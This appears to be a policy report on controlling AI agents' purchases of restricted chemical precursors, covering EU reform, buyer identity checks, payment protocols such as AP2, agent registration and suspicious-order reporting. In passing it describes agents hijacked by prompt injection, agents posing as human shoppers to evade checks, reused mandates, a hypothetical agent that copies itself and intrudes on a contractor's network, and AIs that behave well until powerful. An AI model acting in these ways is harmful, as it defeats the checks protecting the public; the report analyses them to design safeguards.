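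In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform that would ban designer precursors and let the EU list whole families of related chemicals at once. The impact assessment compared a moderate list of 100 to 200 substances with a wide one of 300 to 400. It assumed that a package of measures with either list would reduce trafficking in designer precursors by about 60% for two years, but the additional effect of the wide list could not be predicted. Of 27 national authorities, only six wanted the list to be as wide as possible, while 13 wanted little or no extension. Several countries doubted that they could enforce a very long list.

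Companies would also have to search their product ranges for the newly listed chemicals. The Commission put the one-off cost at €7.7 million for the moderate list and €20.5 million for the wide one, assuming that each of 1,200 companies would spend an hour and a half per substance. That is realistic when a chemical has a standard registry number, but companies said the search would take seven to twelve hours without one. If every substance took that long, the moderate list would cost €36 million to €62 million. The real cost is probably lower, because related chemicals are quicker to check together, but the Commission's estimate still looks too low.

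Members of the European Parliament want to add a faster measure that would let a country temporarily restrict a new substance if it posed a serious or imminent threat, The Brussels Times reports. The Commission would have three months to assess whether the whole EU should act. The members also want companies to report suspicious orders of unlisted precursors. Both ideas would suit a rule for agents. A temporary listing could reach deployers' software within hours and expire automatically if the evidence turned out to be weak.

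According to *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors*, by BILL, an automated tracker of EU legislation, negotiations on the final text of the reform were under way in mid-November 2026, and most of the law would apply three years after it enters into force. Even if negotiators finish early in 2027, most of it would not apply until 2030. Until then, the EU will have to keep amending the present list, as it has done almost every year since 2022.

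Agents could make the gaps in a list easier to exploit. Someone who wants a listed chemical currently has to know enough chemistry to choose a substitute, or find a supplier who does. An agent may be able to suggest a substitute, unless its model provider has trained it to refuse. It might also suggest one to an innocent customer because the original order failed and a similar product was available.

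### Buyers without accepted documents

An identity check shuts out people without a document the seller accepts, who might include a refugee waiting for papers, an older person with an expired passport, or a visitor whose identity card the software doesn't recognise. If 2% of Muse's account holders had no accepted document, a check on every purchase would stop about 220,000 people from using it even for groceries. A check only on listed goods would still let them buy almost everything. The 2% is illustrative, and the true share would vary a lot between countries.

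Some of those people would borrow a friend's account. The friend's name would then appear on orders the friend knew nothing about, making the records less useful to investigators. A strict rule could therefore make identification worse.

There are other ways to check who someone is. US banks can verify a customer without documents, for example by comparing their details with a credit agency's records, although many people without a passport don't have a credit history either. A town hall, an employer or a charity could vouch for someone, or a shop could check them in person. Sellers could also let people buy small amounts without a document, as US law does by exempting single doses of pseudoephedrine from the logbook.

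How much effort a government should put into this depends on the product. It is reasonable to refuse strong acid to someone who can't prove their identity, since a weaker product will usually work. Refusing medicine to someone who is ill is much harder to justify.

### Small sellers

Small and medium-sized firms make up about 92% of the roughly 4,000 companies with an EU licence or registration to trade in drug precursors. Before selling anything, they may have to pay a fee, which ranges from €2.30 for a registration in Poland to €1,700 for a licence or registration in Sweden. Checks on agents would add largely fixed costs. If a verification service charged $2,000 a year, a shop with 100 listed orders would pay $20 per order, while a marketplace with 100,000 would pay two cents.

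Evidence is mixed on whether existing rules burden small firms more than large ones. In the EU's consultation on the reform, 28 of 46 respondents said that the burden was heavier for smaller firms. But in the earlier evaluation, small firms viewed the rules more favourably than large ones did, perhaps because they handle fewer transactions. Moving the paperwork online would help both, but large companies expected to save more on licence applications (about 35%) than small ones (just over 20%).

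A shop that can't afford the checks will probably stop selling the listed products or block agents altogether. Dropping a few dangerous products may do little harm, but blocking all agents would be worse. The shop would lose ordinary sales to larger competitors, and some agents would still use the shop by posing as people.

Governments can lower the cost without weakening the check. Members of the European Parliament have proposed lower licence fees for smaller businesses, and the European Commission suggested that EUDA could build a free tool for finding listed chemicals in a company's product range. Some firms now use commercial software for this, which costs up to €4,000 as a one-off purchase. For dangerous goods, it would be a mistake to exempt small sellers from the check, even though that would be simpler, because a buyer who wanted to avoid it could have an agent find an exempt shop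 in minutes.

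## Linking an agent to a person who answers for it

A seller who asks for a name when an agent orders acid will probably get one, but the agent may have copied it from a file. The seller needs identity binding, a technical or legal link from an agent's actions to an identified principal. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, divide this into authenticating someone's identity and linking that identity to the agent or its actions. They compare it to car registration, where a number plate doesn't show other drivers the owner's name, but the authorities can look it up.

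Payment companies have made more progress on linking agents to people than on identifying those people. Their systems can show that a particular agent had permission to place a particular order, but they often rely on another company to identify who gave that permission.

### One order, step by step

Suppose a chemistry teacher wants an agent to restock a school laboratory. The agent may spend up to $200, only on laboratory supplies, and only until Friday. A complete procedure would go like this:

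1. Verifying the principal: a bank or identity service checks the teacher's passport, and confirms with the school that the teacher may buy on its behalf.
2. Issuing a credential: the agent gets a private key, which it uses to sign messages, and a matching public key, which lets others check the signatures. The identity service signs a record linking the public key to the teacher.
3. Signing a mandate: the teacher reads the three limits on a screen that the agent doesn't control, and approves them with a fingerprint. The result is a mandate, a signed digital record of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy and on what terms.
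4. Presenting it: the agent fills a basket with $184 of glassware, gloves and dilute acid, signs the order and sends it to the seller with the mandate.
5. Checking it: the seller's software tests the signatures, the date, the total and the category of each product, and asks whether anyone has cancelled the mandate.
6. Logging it: the seller keeps the order, the mandate and the result of each test.
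7. Revoking it: if someone steals the teacher's laptop on Thursday, the teacher cancels the credential, and the next seller to check it refuses the order.

The software would refuse a $214 basket or a $12 kettle, which fits the budget but isn't a laboratory supply. Revocation stops only future orders, so it can't recall a parcel that has already left the warehouse.

### How Google's protocol handles the mandate

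Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers how to sign, present and check a mandate, but leaves others to verify the customer beforehand.

AP2 divides the mandate in two. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the company that supplies the payment details, such as a digital wallet, and to the seller's payment processor, and may also go to the card network. The customer approves the final basket if they are present. If they want the agent to shop alone, they approve a set of limits instead, and the agent later signs the final order with its own key.

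In both cases, the customer gives approval on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary software with no AI model. The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent could still propose a bad mandate, but it couldn't change what the customer sees on that screen.

The sample order in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is similar to the teacher's. The customer lets the agent spend up to $200 on one model of trainers at one shop, and the agent buys a pair for $199. The permission expires after an hour, in line with AP2's advice to keep permissions as short as the task allows.

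The teacher's category limit would be harder to set up. AP2 defines limits on the shop, the individual product, the amount, the total budget and the date, but not on the type of product. Developers can add one if they specify its name, its data format and how to evaluate it. However, the seller both labels the products and checks the limits on goods, so if a shop filed strong acid under "cleaning", the sale would pass the shop's own check. For dangerous goods, a category should therefore depend on something the shop can't choose, such as a chemical's registry number and concentration.

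If the limits leave something unresolved, the seller's software can also return an error that requires the customer to approve the final basket personally. AP2 includes this step mainly for vague requests, but a chemical supplier could use it for every restricted product to get fresh approval from the customer instead of relying on a general permission given days earlier.

### What the seller can prove afterwards

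In AP2, the seller signs a record of the basket and its prices. Both mandates contain a hash of this record, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing one price would produce a different hash. If the teacher's school disputes the order, an investigator can recalculate the hash and compare it with the one in each mandate.

If everything matches, the seller can show what it offered, that the agent's key was used to approve that basket, that it was within the signed limits, and that the payment was for the same goods. This is much better evidence than most shops have after an ordinary online sale, when they may know only that someone used a customer's login.

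The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets either the customer or the agent provider, the company that supplies the agent, sign for a purchase. The sample order uses the provider's key. The seller can then prove that the provider vouched for the customer's approval, so the evidence of who approved the purchase is only as good as the provider's honesty and security. Neither mandate has a standard field for the customer's legal name.

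AP2 also doesn't specify how long companies should keep the records or how an investigator would retrieve them, so a seller couldn't meet the EU's 18-month record-keeping duty just by adopting the protocol.

A valid mandate proves that the agent is authorized to place an order, but it doesn't prove that the order has a harmless purpose. The teacher's mandate would look the same if the acid were for an attack. A principal who means harm has a good reason to sign a proper mandate, because it makes the order look more respectable. Mandates are more effective against an agent that exceeds its instructions or has been hijacked by an outsider, since the mandate's limits can stop the order. Against a malicious principal, they help mainly by making it harder for the principal to blame the software afterwards.

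A purpose field would help a little. The teacher could sign a statement that the acid was for lessons, much like the EU form for business customers. Making a false statement could be an offence, but someone would still have to judge whether the statement was plausible.

A signature also does not show that the teacher had the school's permission. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current protocols can establish technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible or whether anyone validly granted the authority. In the teacher's case, the missing evidence is the school's confirmation in the first step. Cryptography later in the process cannot replace it.

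### What other payment systems tell the seller

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly helps shops tell approved agents from other automated traffic. The agent signs each request to the shop's website, and the shop checks the signature with the agent's public key, according to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that the shop, or a company that runs its web infrastructure, compares the signature with Visa's registry of approved agents.

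The agent also sends information about its intent and the customer, and can add payment details. "Intent" here means that the agent wants to look at or buy a product, not what the customer will do with it. According to Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*, the customer information shows whether the person already has an account with the shop or has dealt with it before. Visa's *From bot to buyer* presents this as a way for shops to give customers a logged-in experience. This helps with loyalty points, but a chemical supplier would still have to verify a new customer.

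Mastercard Agent Pay builds more of the link between agent and customer into the payment. Mastercard registers the agent and replaces the customer's card number with a token, a substitute number tied to that agent and to the customer's permission. The bank that issued the card can connect the token to the customer. The seller learns that a registered agent is paying, but this is not proof of the customer's identity.

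The x402 protocol, developed by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets an agent pay without a card or an account with the seller. It uses stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. When an agent requests something that costs money, the seller's server replies with a price and a payment address. The agent signs a payment from its wallet and repeats the request, and the server delivers once it confirms the payment. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes agents using x402 to pay for data connections and other digital services.

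The seller sees a wallet address, which doesn't show who controls the wallet. An exchange may have verified the person who first bought the stablecoins, but that person can send them to a wallet that nobody has checked. Gong points out that decentralised finance already lets software-controlled addresses transact without an account designed for a human. A seller of physical goods also gets a delivery address, but a seller of digital services may get only the wallet address.

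| System | What the seller can check | Whom or what this identifies | Who may know the principal's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | A signed permission covering this basket | The holder of the customer's key, or the company that provides the agent | The agent provider, the wallet company or the card issuer |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | A signature from an agent in Visa's registry | The agent, and the customer if the shop already knows them | The card issuer, and the shop if the customer has an account |
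| Mastercard Agent Pay | A payment token tied to a registered agent | The agent | The card issuer |
| x402 | A payment from a wallet | A wallet address | An exchange or wallet company, or possibly nobody |

Companies are trying to connect these systems. Gordon reports that the shared framework Ant International, Mastercard and Visa began developing in September will go through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank. Visa is working with Coinbase on compatibility with x402, according to Electronic Payments International. AP2's published sample code includes an agent that pays through x402 while its customer is away. An x402 payment could then come with evidence of the customer's permission, but the seller would know the customer's identity only if somebody had verified it and agreed to share it.

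The reliability of a registry of approved agents also depends on how carefully someone vets them. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often carried out no checks. They cite research finding that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, because the certificate appealed most to sites that needed to look respectable. A know-your-agent badge could have the same effect if it were easy to get.

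### Where the link breaks

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, and that 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, which are passwords that one program uses to access another. If ten employees' agents use the same key, a supplier's log shows that the company placed an order but not which employee asked for it. Cancelling the key after one agent misbehaves also stops the other nine.

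When an agent uses a person's ordinary login, the seller's records show the customer, not the agent, placing the order. Otsuka and colleagues describe a better method, in which the login service issues a token that names the customer and the agent in separate fields. A shop could then let the agent compare prices but ask the customer to confirm a restricted purchase. This method requires the agent's cooperation, because an agent that types a password into a web page can look just like its owner.

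Even a separate key doesn't show who is controlling the agent. In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose that an agent store its owner's biometric data, such as a face or fingerprint template, and work only after recognising the owner. The agent would also produce a zero-knowledge proof that the registered program was running and had recognised its registered owner. This kind of proof lets a seller confirm a fact without seeing the private data behind it.

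The identity check would stop a thief who copied the key, and anyone who secretly replaced the program. It would do much less against prompt injection, because the correct program, started by the correct owner, can still follow instructions on a malicious web page. Otsuka and colleagues make the more general point that a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. Even with a good identity check, a limit on each purchase is necessary.

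Sub-agents, which are helpers that an agent starts to do part of its task, make the chain longer. Suppose the teacher's agent passes $80 of its $200 allowance to a sub-agent that buys glassware. That sub-agent should be able to pass some of the money to another, but never more than $80, and each seller should be able to trace the permission back to the teacher. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that enforces such limits and keeps permission traceable over several steps. AP2's current version leaves out delegation between shopping agents.

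Without such a standard, two sub-agents could each present the full $200 mandate to a different shop and spend $400 in total. AP2 forbids an agent from reusing a mandate unless a seller has rejected the previous attempt, but a hijacked agent may ignore the rule. Each shop would see only one order within the limit, but a wallet company that sees both payments could catch the duplicate.

An agent and its sub-agents all act for the same principal, so a shared identity may be enough to find that person. Finding out what went wrong also requires records that show which agent made each decision. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical homeowner who asks an agent to speed up the internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the agents used a defence contractor's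 network. Some of the agents no longer exist by then, so the records have to outlast them.

Some principals run the agent themselves on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. No company then has to verify the user, keep a log or be able to switch the agent off. The principal can still get a credential from a bank or a government, and a seller can require one. But a principal who wants to stay hidden can skip the credential and have the agent pose as a human shopper. This is another reason to check buyers of restricted chemicals, whether the order seems to come from a person or an agent.

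### Registering the agent as a company

Arbel and colleagues propose the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, a new kind of company that AI agents would run but identifiable humans would have to own. It could hold money, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Every action would need a digital certificate unique to that A-corp. An order with the certificate would be traceable to the human owners, and one without it would have no legal effect on the company. The AI in charge could give other agents narrower permissions.

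They distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity, which they compare to banks' KYC rules, ties an agent's action to a human. "Thick" identity separates one agent from another, even when agents copy themselves or work in groups, so that the law can penalise the agent responsible. Their economic argument for thick identity is that agents need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so those running an A-corp would have an incentive to keep its certificate away from agents with different goals. A-corps that failed to do this would lose their resources and disappear, and the survivors would behave like single actors that respond to fines.

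Thin identity is the more useful part for a purchase check, and it could work whether or not AI agents respond to fines. However, the registered owner has to be the person in control. People already use nominees to hide who owns a company, and someone who can find a straw buyer for a chemical can probably find a straw owner for an A-corp. Setting up an A-corp for a teacher's $200 order would also be excessive. A-corps suit an agent that trades for months with its own budget much better than one that occasionally buys shoes.

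A larger objection to letting AIs control property is that they could accumulate wealth and influence at people's expense. Arbel and colleagues discuss this danger and the possibility that an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave. They also argue that voluntary registration wouldn't be enough, so a government would need to require it, and would take on these risks across much of the economy.

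Blycha and colleagues would instead register agents as legal objects, each tied to an identified person or company. The register would also link to machine-readable rules that software checks whenever the agent acts. This seems simpler than the A-corp for ordinary shopping, because the agent couldn't own anything. But as with the A-corp, people who mean harm can decline to register, so sellers would have to recognise and refuse unregistered agents.

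### Hiding the name until an authority asks

A seller may not need to see the principal's name if an authority can find it later. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), by researchers connected with a Chinese national identity system, describes how that system makes this possible. The researchers had built the system and planned to open it to the public in the third quarter of 2026.

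The system divides the information between two government bodies. A person first proves their identity to the Ministry of Public Security, which checks their face and gives the State Information Center a reference number but no name. The Center then links that number to the person's agents and issues each agent a credential. When an agent calls a service that requires accountability, it proves that a verified person answers for it. The service keeps the proof but never sees the person's name or reference number.

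To trace an agent, a legal authority first orders the State Information Center to hand over the agent's reference number, and then orders the ministry to say whose it is. Under this arrangement, which He and colleagues call split-knowledge binding, a hacker who broke into one database would get the names or the agents, but not both. The Center can also revoke an agent's credential without revealing a name, because services check the credential on every call that requires one and refuse it if it has been revoked.

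The protection is much weaker against the state, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Both bodies belong to the same government, and nothing technical stops an authority from compelling both. Each keeps its own log, but no overseer can currently combine the two to check every trace. The system doesn't notify the person being traced. The Center can also see that a group of agents belongs to one unnamed person and build a profile of that person. He and colleagues conclude that the design is defensible only where the tracing authority is credibly constrained, and they decline to judge whether China meets that condition.

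They compare it with two alternatives:

- The European digital identity wallet lets people choose which details to reveal. This protects them better against the state, but someone can avoid accountability by choosing to reveal nothing.
- In a threshold system, several organisations hold parts of a secret, and a minimum number must cooperate to reveal a name. If three of five had to agree, two corrupt ones could do nothing, but a legitimate investigation would fail if three were unavailable.

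He and colleagues accept that a threshold system would resist abuse better, but they chose the two-agency design because the national identity service already worked that way. A state might appoint all five organisations, so a threshold system would help only if those organisations were independent.

Split-knowledge binding has particular disadvantages for dangerous goods. A person verifies their identity once and can then link any number of agents, each of which looks like a separate customer to a shop. Ten agents could each buy the maximum amount of a chemical. A shop that banned one agent might deal with another the next day without realising that both had the same principal. The State Information Center could add up their purchases, but only if the shops reported them.

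A straw buyer can also pass the face check and lend the resulting credentials to someone else. One group of researchers expects a market in verified identities to develop, as it has under other real-name rules. An investigator would then reach a real person who may know little about the order, and would have to work out who recruited that person. Someone harmed by an agent also can't find out whom to sue unless an authority agrees to trace the agent's owner.

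### How much the seller should know

Chan and colleagues warn that reducing anonymity can expose people to harassment, discourage whistleblowers and make it riskier to express new ideas. Agents can increase these risks because one identifier may link a person's medicine, books, travel and political donations. Companies that collect names also create databases that criminals could steal.

Splitting the information between companies reduces the risk without making the buyer untraceable. In AP2, the seller sees the goods, while the wallet company gets a payment mandate with the seller, the amount and a hash of the basket instead of its contents. The agent also shows each company only the limits that company needs to check. However, a payment company may miss a worrying purchase because it may not know what the customer bought.

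Removing names doesn't guarantee privacy. Under the Chinese system, services that compare their records can follow one agent from site to site. The agent's behaviour may reveal its owner, He and colleagues note, for instance if it books appointments for a single household. With physical goods, the delivery address often reveals the owner immediately. Anonymous credentials therefore protect people more when an agent buys data or software than when it orders a parcel to their home.

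For most purchases, it is enough that the payment company knows who the customer is, since investigators can ask it for a name if they have legal grounds. For digital services that could help someone cause serious harm, a hidden but traceable identity is a better compromise, provided that courts control the tracing and the government publishes how often it happens.

Restricted chemicals justify less anonymity. A credential that hid the buyer's name wouldn't satisfy the EU's identity checks. The seller should get a verified name and the principal's personal approval of the order. A government could still limit what other companies learn. If it wanted to cap purchases across shops, for example, it could give each buyer a number used only for restricted chemicals. A central register could then add up the purchases made by all of a person's agents without storing their name.

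## Finding and reporting suspicious orders

An order can be harmful even if the buyer's name is verified and the mandate is signed, so someone still has to notice and report suspicious orders. Shops that sell explosives precursors depend largely on what staff see and hear at the counter. Staff can observe much less when an agent orders online, although agents leave some traces that human shoppers don't.

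### What sellers look for

The warning signs in the European Commission's guidelines include an unusual amount, strength or combination of products. Staff should also notice what the customer knows about the product and is willing to explain, the customer's manner, and any odd requests about payment, delivery or proof of identity. The Commission publishes only a general list of signs and reserves a further part for its Standing Committee on Precursors, presumably so that buyers can't study it.

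A single sign should make a seller more attentive but doesn't always require a report. Sellers must also avoid applying the signs in a discriminatory way. This is a real danger with at least one sign, a buyer who isn't the usual type of customer.

The guidelines suggest that larger sellers use software to look for worrying combinations and add up small purchases by the same customer. Sellers can also review past sales every week or month for unusual quantities or a cluster of sales in one area. This may reveal a pattern that no single sale did, but possibly weeks after the goods arrived.

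### What changes when software places the order

When an AI agent places an order, shop staff can't observe the customer's manner at all. This is probably a smaller loss than it seems, because plenty of honest people are awkward with shop assistants, and staff can't misjudge a customer's appearance if they never see the customer.

Losing the customer's own explanation is more serious. A person who has never handled strong acid may struggle to say how they will store it. An agent can answer fluently whoever its principal is, so a good answer is only weak evidence that the order is legitimate. Some responses that would be warning signs from a human customer can also be innocent from an agent. It might refuse a weaker product because its instructions name an exact strength, or decline to send an identity document because its deployer doesn't allow it.

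Signs that concern the goods themselves survive. A hairdresser's order for industrial quantities of acid is just as strange when an agent places it.

Banks expect similar trouble with their own monitoring. Gorelov, in *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, gives the example of a customer whose agent checks an account every day and moves anything above $2,000 into savings. Systems built around human habits could wrongly flag these transfers as abnormal. Faquir and Werle (2025), in *Agentic Commerce*, worry that criminals could cause the opposite error by setting an agent's limits so that its transactions resemble ordinary shopping. Both errors are plausible, but neither article offers data on how often they happen.

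Agents also create new signs of suspicious orders. One is timing, since few people could place related orders at eight shops within a minute. Another is nearly identical explanations from several customers' agents for buying a chemical, which may mean one person controls all the accounts. A third possible sign is a link between orders at different shops, such as a shared delivery address, or a refusal at one shop followed immediately by an attempt at the next.

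None of these is strong evidence on its own. Honest agents are also fast, and agents built on the same model often phrase things alike. Links between shops look more promising, but a shop can't see them in its own records.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose agents place 10 million orders a year, of which 100 are malicious. A screening program catches 90% of the malicious orders and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That sounds accurate, but the share of its flags that are right is:

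(0.9 × 100) ÷ (0.9 × 100 + 0.01 × 9,999,900) = 90 ÷ 100,089

So only about one in 1,100 flagged orders is malicious. Still, a flagged order is about 90 times as likely to be malicious as an order picked at random. That justifies a quick second look, but not a visit from the police.

Better software alone is unlikely to solve this. For one in ten flags to be correct, the program would have to flag only one in about 12,000 harmless orders, instead of one in 100, and still catch 90 of the malicious ones.

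Screening fewer orders helps much more. Suppose 200,000 of the orders are for listed goods, and 80 of those are malicious. If the program screens only these 200,000, it catches 72 malicious orders and flags about 2,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 29 is correct. A second check by a trained reviewer improves the result again. The table assumes the reviewer dismisses 95% of the false flags but also mistakenly dismisses 10% of the correct ones.

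| What the seller does | Malicious orders caught, out of 100 | Harmless orders flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens all orders | 90 | 99,999 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Screens all orders, then reviews the flags | 81 | 5,000 | 1 in 63 |
| Screens listed goods only | 72 | 1,999 | 1 in 29 |
| Screens listed goods, then reviews the flags | 65 | 100 | 2 in 5 |

In the last row, 35 malicious orders get through, 20 of them for goods that nobody screened. But the first row isn't a practical alternative, because reviewing all those flags at ten minutes each would take about 16,700 hours a year, or roughly ten full-time staff. The flags on listed goods would take about 350 hours. A reviewer who sees one real case in 1,100 flags will also probably get into the habit of dismissing everything.

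The second check works this well only if it uses new information. Another program checking the same order would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes, but a phone call to the school that supposedly wants the acid could reveal whether the order is legitimate.

The result also depends on how many malicious orders there are, which nobody knows. If there were ten instead of 100, with eight of them for listed goods, only about one report in 16 would be right even after both improvements. And the program would soon catch less than 90% if buyers learned what it looks for.

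### How useful banks' reports are

Banks have reported suspicious customers for decades. In the United States, they and other financial firms send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives a total of 4.8 million for the year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Firms also filed 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which the law requires even when nothing looks suspicious.

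FinCEN's review doesn't give the share of suspicious activity reports that investigators use. The available estimates are old or mix different kinds of report:

- The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, found that about 4% of 640,000 suspicious activity reports from 2017 led to any follow-up by law enforcement.
- CSBS, which represents state bank supervisors, puts the share of suspicious activity and cash reports that law enforcement uses at under 6%.
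- Law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of cash reports through FinCEN's portal between 2014 and 2023, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024).

Official figures show more clearly what the reports contribute to investigations. In fiscal year 2025, 11.7% of the cases that Internal Revenue Service (IRS) criminal investigators opened began with a filing from a financial firm or other business, and about nine in ten of those filings were suspicious activity reports. But 88.6% of all the cases had at least one filing about the main suspect. Investigators therefore find the reports useful far more often for pursuing a crime they already know about than for discovering one.

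In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, Anthony (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, takes this as proof that the system has failed. Anthony estimates that reports started only about 275 IRS investigations in the year. That number seems to cover only suspicious activity reports, and the same method gives about 308 for all types of filing. Both numbers leave out every other agency, because FinCEN didn't publish how many FBI cases began with a report. FinCEN does say that the FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" such reports, but a report's contribution could range from providing a crucial tip to confirming an address.

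The IRS views the data much more favourably. Its head of criminal investigation, Guy Ficco, called it "often the first signal that something isn't right" in Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. Given the 11.7% figure, "often" is an exaggeration. The agency also cites a 98% conviction rate in cases with a filing, but this proves little without the conviction rate for cases without one. Teams that meet regularly in 94 court districts to read the reports and pass on leads provide better evidence. They seized assets worth $385.4 million over three years, according to the IRS.

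Anthony argues that if reports help mainly after a crime is known, investigators should get a warrant and ask the bank for its records. But they first need to know which bank to ask. US law partly solves this by letting FinCEN ask financial firms whether they have accounts or transactions connected with a suspect. In fiscal year 2025, it sent 1,065 requests covering 6,883 people and organisations, and got 64,259 positive responses. The firms search records they already hold, so nobody has to report millions of customers in advance.

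For dangerous goods, a report that becomes useful only after the crime may be far too late. The financial reports also look less useful for terrorism than for organised crime. They were linked to 15.1% of the FBI's active international terrorism investigations, compared with 47.6% of those in its organised drug crime programme. Reports on chemicals could be more useful, since buying a precursor is a much more specific step towards an attack than moving a few thousand dollars.

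### Why banks report too much

A bank that fails to report a criminal can face a large penalty, while a needless report takes only the time to write it. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025. Banks have responded by filing needless reports. Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* describes reports that covered unusual but lawful conduct and often left out the information investigators needed.

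For years, banks also felt they had to document their reasons when they decided not to report. In October 2025, federal agencies clarified that this was not required, according to guidance from the NCUA (2025), the regulator of credit unions. In July 2026, following similar proposals by other agencies, the Federal Reserve proposed a rule under which supervisors would concentrate on punishing "significant or systemic" failures instead of technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

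A Bank Policy Institute survey found that banks spend an average of 21.41 hours on each suspicious activity report, while FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. For 4.8 million reports a year, the total would be about 100 million hours by the survey's figure and 10 million by FinCEN's. Anthony cites an industry estimate that complying with the whole system costs $59 billion a year, but this covers much more than writing reports.

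AI will make reports easier to write, which could worsen the excess of reports. An expert quoted by Thomson Reuters expects AI agents at banks to produce more reports and "not necessarily better" ones. The same could easily happen with agents' purchases. If a deployer's software can detect an odd order and write the report in seconds, the deployer has a strong incentive to send thousands and leave the police to work out which ones matter.

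### When to report, and how fast

A reporting duty can use a fixed threshold, like the $10,000 one for cash, or rely on someone's judgement. A fixed threshold is easy to enforce but produces many useless reports. US businesses filed about 167 million cash reports in ten years, and GAO concluded that FinCEN could reduce the number of unused reports without making the reports less useful to investigators. If the threshold had risen with inflation since 1972, it would have been $72,880 in 2023, and businesses would have filed at least 90% fewer reports each year.

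Raising the reporting threshold that far could exclude useful reports, though. According to Accounting Today, the main suspect had a cash report under $20,000 in nearly half of the investigations the IRS opened in fiscal year 2025. Many useful reports may therefore be small, even if most small reports are useless.

When agents buy listed goods, sellers could avoid this dilemma by recording every sale but reporting an order only when a trained person has reasonable grounds for suspicion. Investigators could then request the other records once they had a suspect. Sellers should also report suspicious orders they refuse, as the EU already requires for precursors. To discourage companies from reporting orders just to protect themselves, inspectors should judge whether a company has a sensible procedure and follows it, and not punish it for each order it misses.

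The reporting deadline matters more for suspicious orders than it does in banking. US banks generally have 30 days to file a report after detecting suspicious facts, or 60 if they can't identify a suspect, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. The EU's 24-hour deadline for precursors is much better, but an online shop with an automated warehouse could still ship the goods before anyone looks at the order.

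For physical goods, requiring the review before dispatch would make more sense. British financial rules show how this could work. A business that suspects it is about to handle criminal property can ask the authorities for consent first. The authorities received 57,666 of these requests in the year to March 2025, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). They took an average of 2.8 days to decide, and the process kept a record £382.6 million from suspected criminals, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026).

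Waiting three days for acid is a small inconvenience, and in the last row of the table, the delay would affect only 100 harmless orders out of 10 million. Holding every order that the broadest screen flagged would delay 100,000 harmless orders, including many grocery orders.

### Who receives the report, and what they send back

Reports about chemicals should go to people who understand chemicals. For precursors, the EU's national contact points are the obvious choice, whichever company has to send the report. If the reports went to a financial agency such as FinCEN, a few hundred urgent ones could get lost among millions of financial reports.

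Agents make it more likely that related orders will cross borders. Under the EU rules, one agent trying shops in five countries could generate a separate report in each. Financial intelligence agencies share information across borders through the Egmont Group, which has 182 members. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN received 1,131 requests from foreign agencies and answered 1,115 of them. Contact points for chemicals would need a similar but faster network, preferably a shared system that alerts them when two reports concern the same buyer.

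Those who report suspicious orders also need to know whether their reports were useful. The European Commission encourages sellers to set up a feedback loop with their contact point so they can refine their screening. US banks long received too little feedback. American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says* covers GAO's finding that poor information on how law enforcement uses suspicious activity reports had hindered FinCEN. In March 2025, the IRS began a programme to give banks feedback on their filings.

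A contact point could start by marking each report as harmless, useful or unresolved. Since real attacks are rare, most shops would never hear that they had stopped one, but they would learn which kinds of harmless order they keep flagging. Feedback can't reveal the malicious orders that a shop missed, so an authority also needs to make test purchases.

### Pooling information between shops

To catch an order spread across several shops, somebody has to compare the shops' records. US banks can already compare theirs under section 314(b) of the Patriot Act, which lets registered financial firms share information to identify money laundering or terrorism. More than 7,200 firms have registered, and about 65,000 suspicious activity reports mentioned the arrangement in fiscal year 2025. That is only 1.4% of all suspicious activity reports that year, so permission to share doesn't mean that firms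 will do it routinely.

Part of the reason may be fear of lawsuits. *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* (Pape, 2026) reports that in June 2026 FinCEN clarified what banks can share to stop scams and confirmed that they can share it in real time. The Bank Policy Institute welcomed this but wants Congress to write the protection into law. Chemical sellers and marketplaces would need a similar protection, because section 314(b) is for financial firms.

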